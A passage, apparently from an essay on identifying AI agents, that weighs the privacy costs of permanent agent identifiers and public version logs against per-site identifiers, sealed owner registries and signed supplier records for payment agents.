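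How much privacy is lost depends on who has to be identified. Booth and colleagues want to link agents to specific users and log their actions, which makes sense inside a company that must explain its own payments. On the open internet, an agent that presented the same permanent identifier to a pharmacy, a divorce lawyer and an employer would let them, or anyone who obtained their records, connect the visits. ANS also records every new version of an agent in a public log, so a competitor could see how often Brightwell changes its software.

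Separate identifiers for each site would prevent most of this tracking. A registry could seal the owner's name and disclose it only after an incident, which would still have helped WorkOS find out whose agent had copied its records. But whoever holds the sealed names would be an attractive target for thieves and governments.

Checking a supplier requires much less disclosure. As a business, Brightwell wants customers to find and pay it, so publishing its domain and company number does it little harm. A payment agent can verify those details without revealing its own user to any registry, as long as it can check a signed record it already has instead of querying the registry each time.
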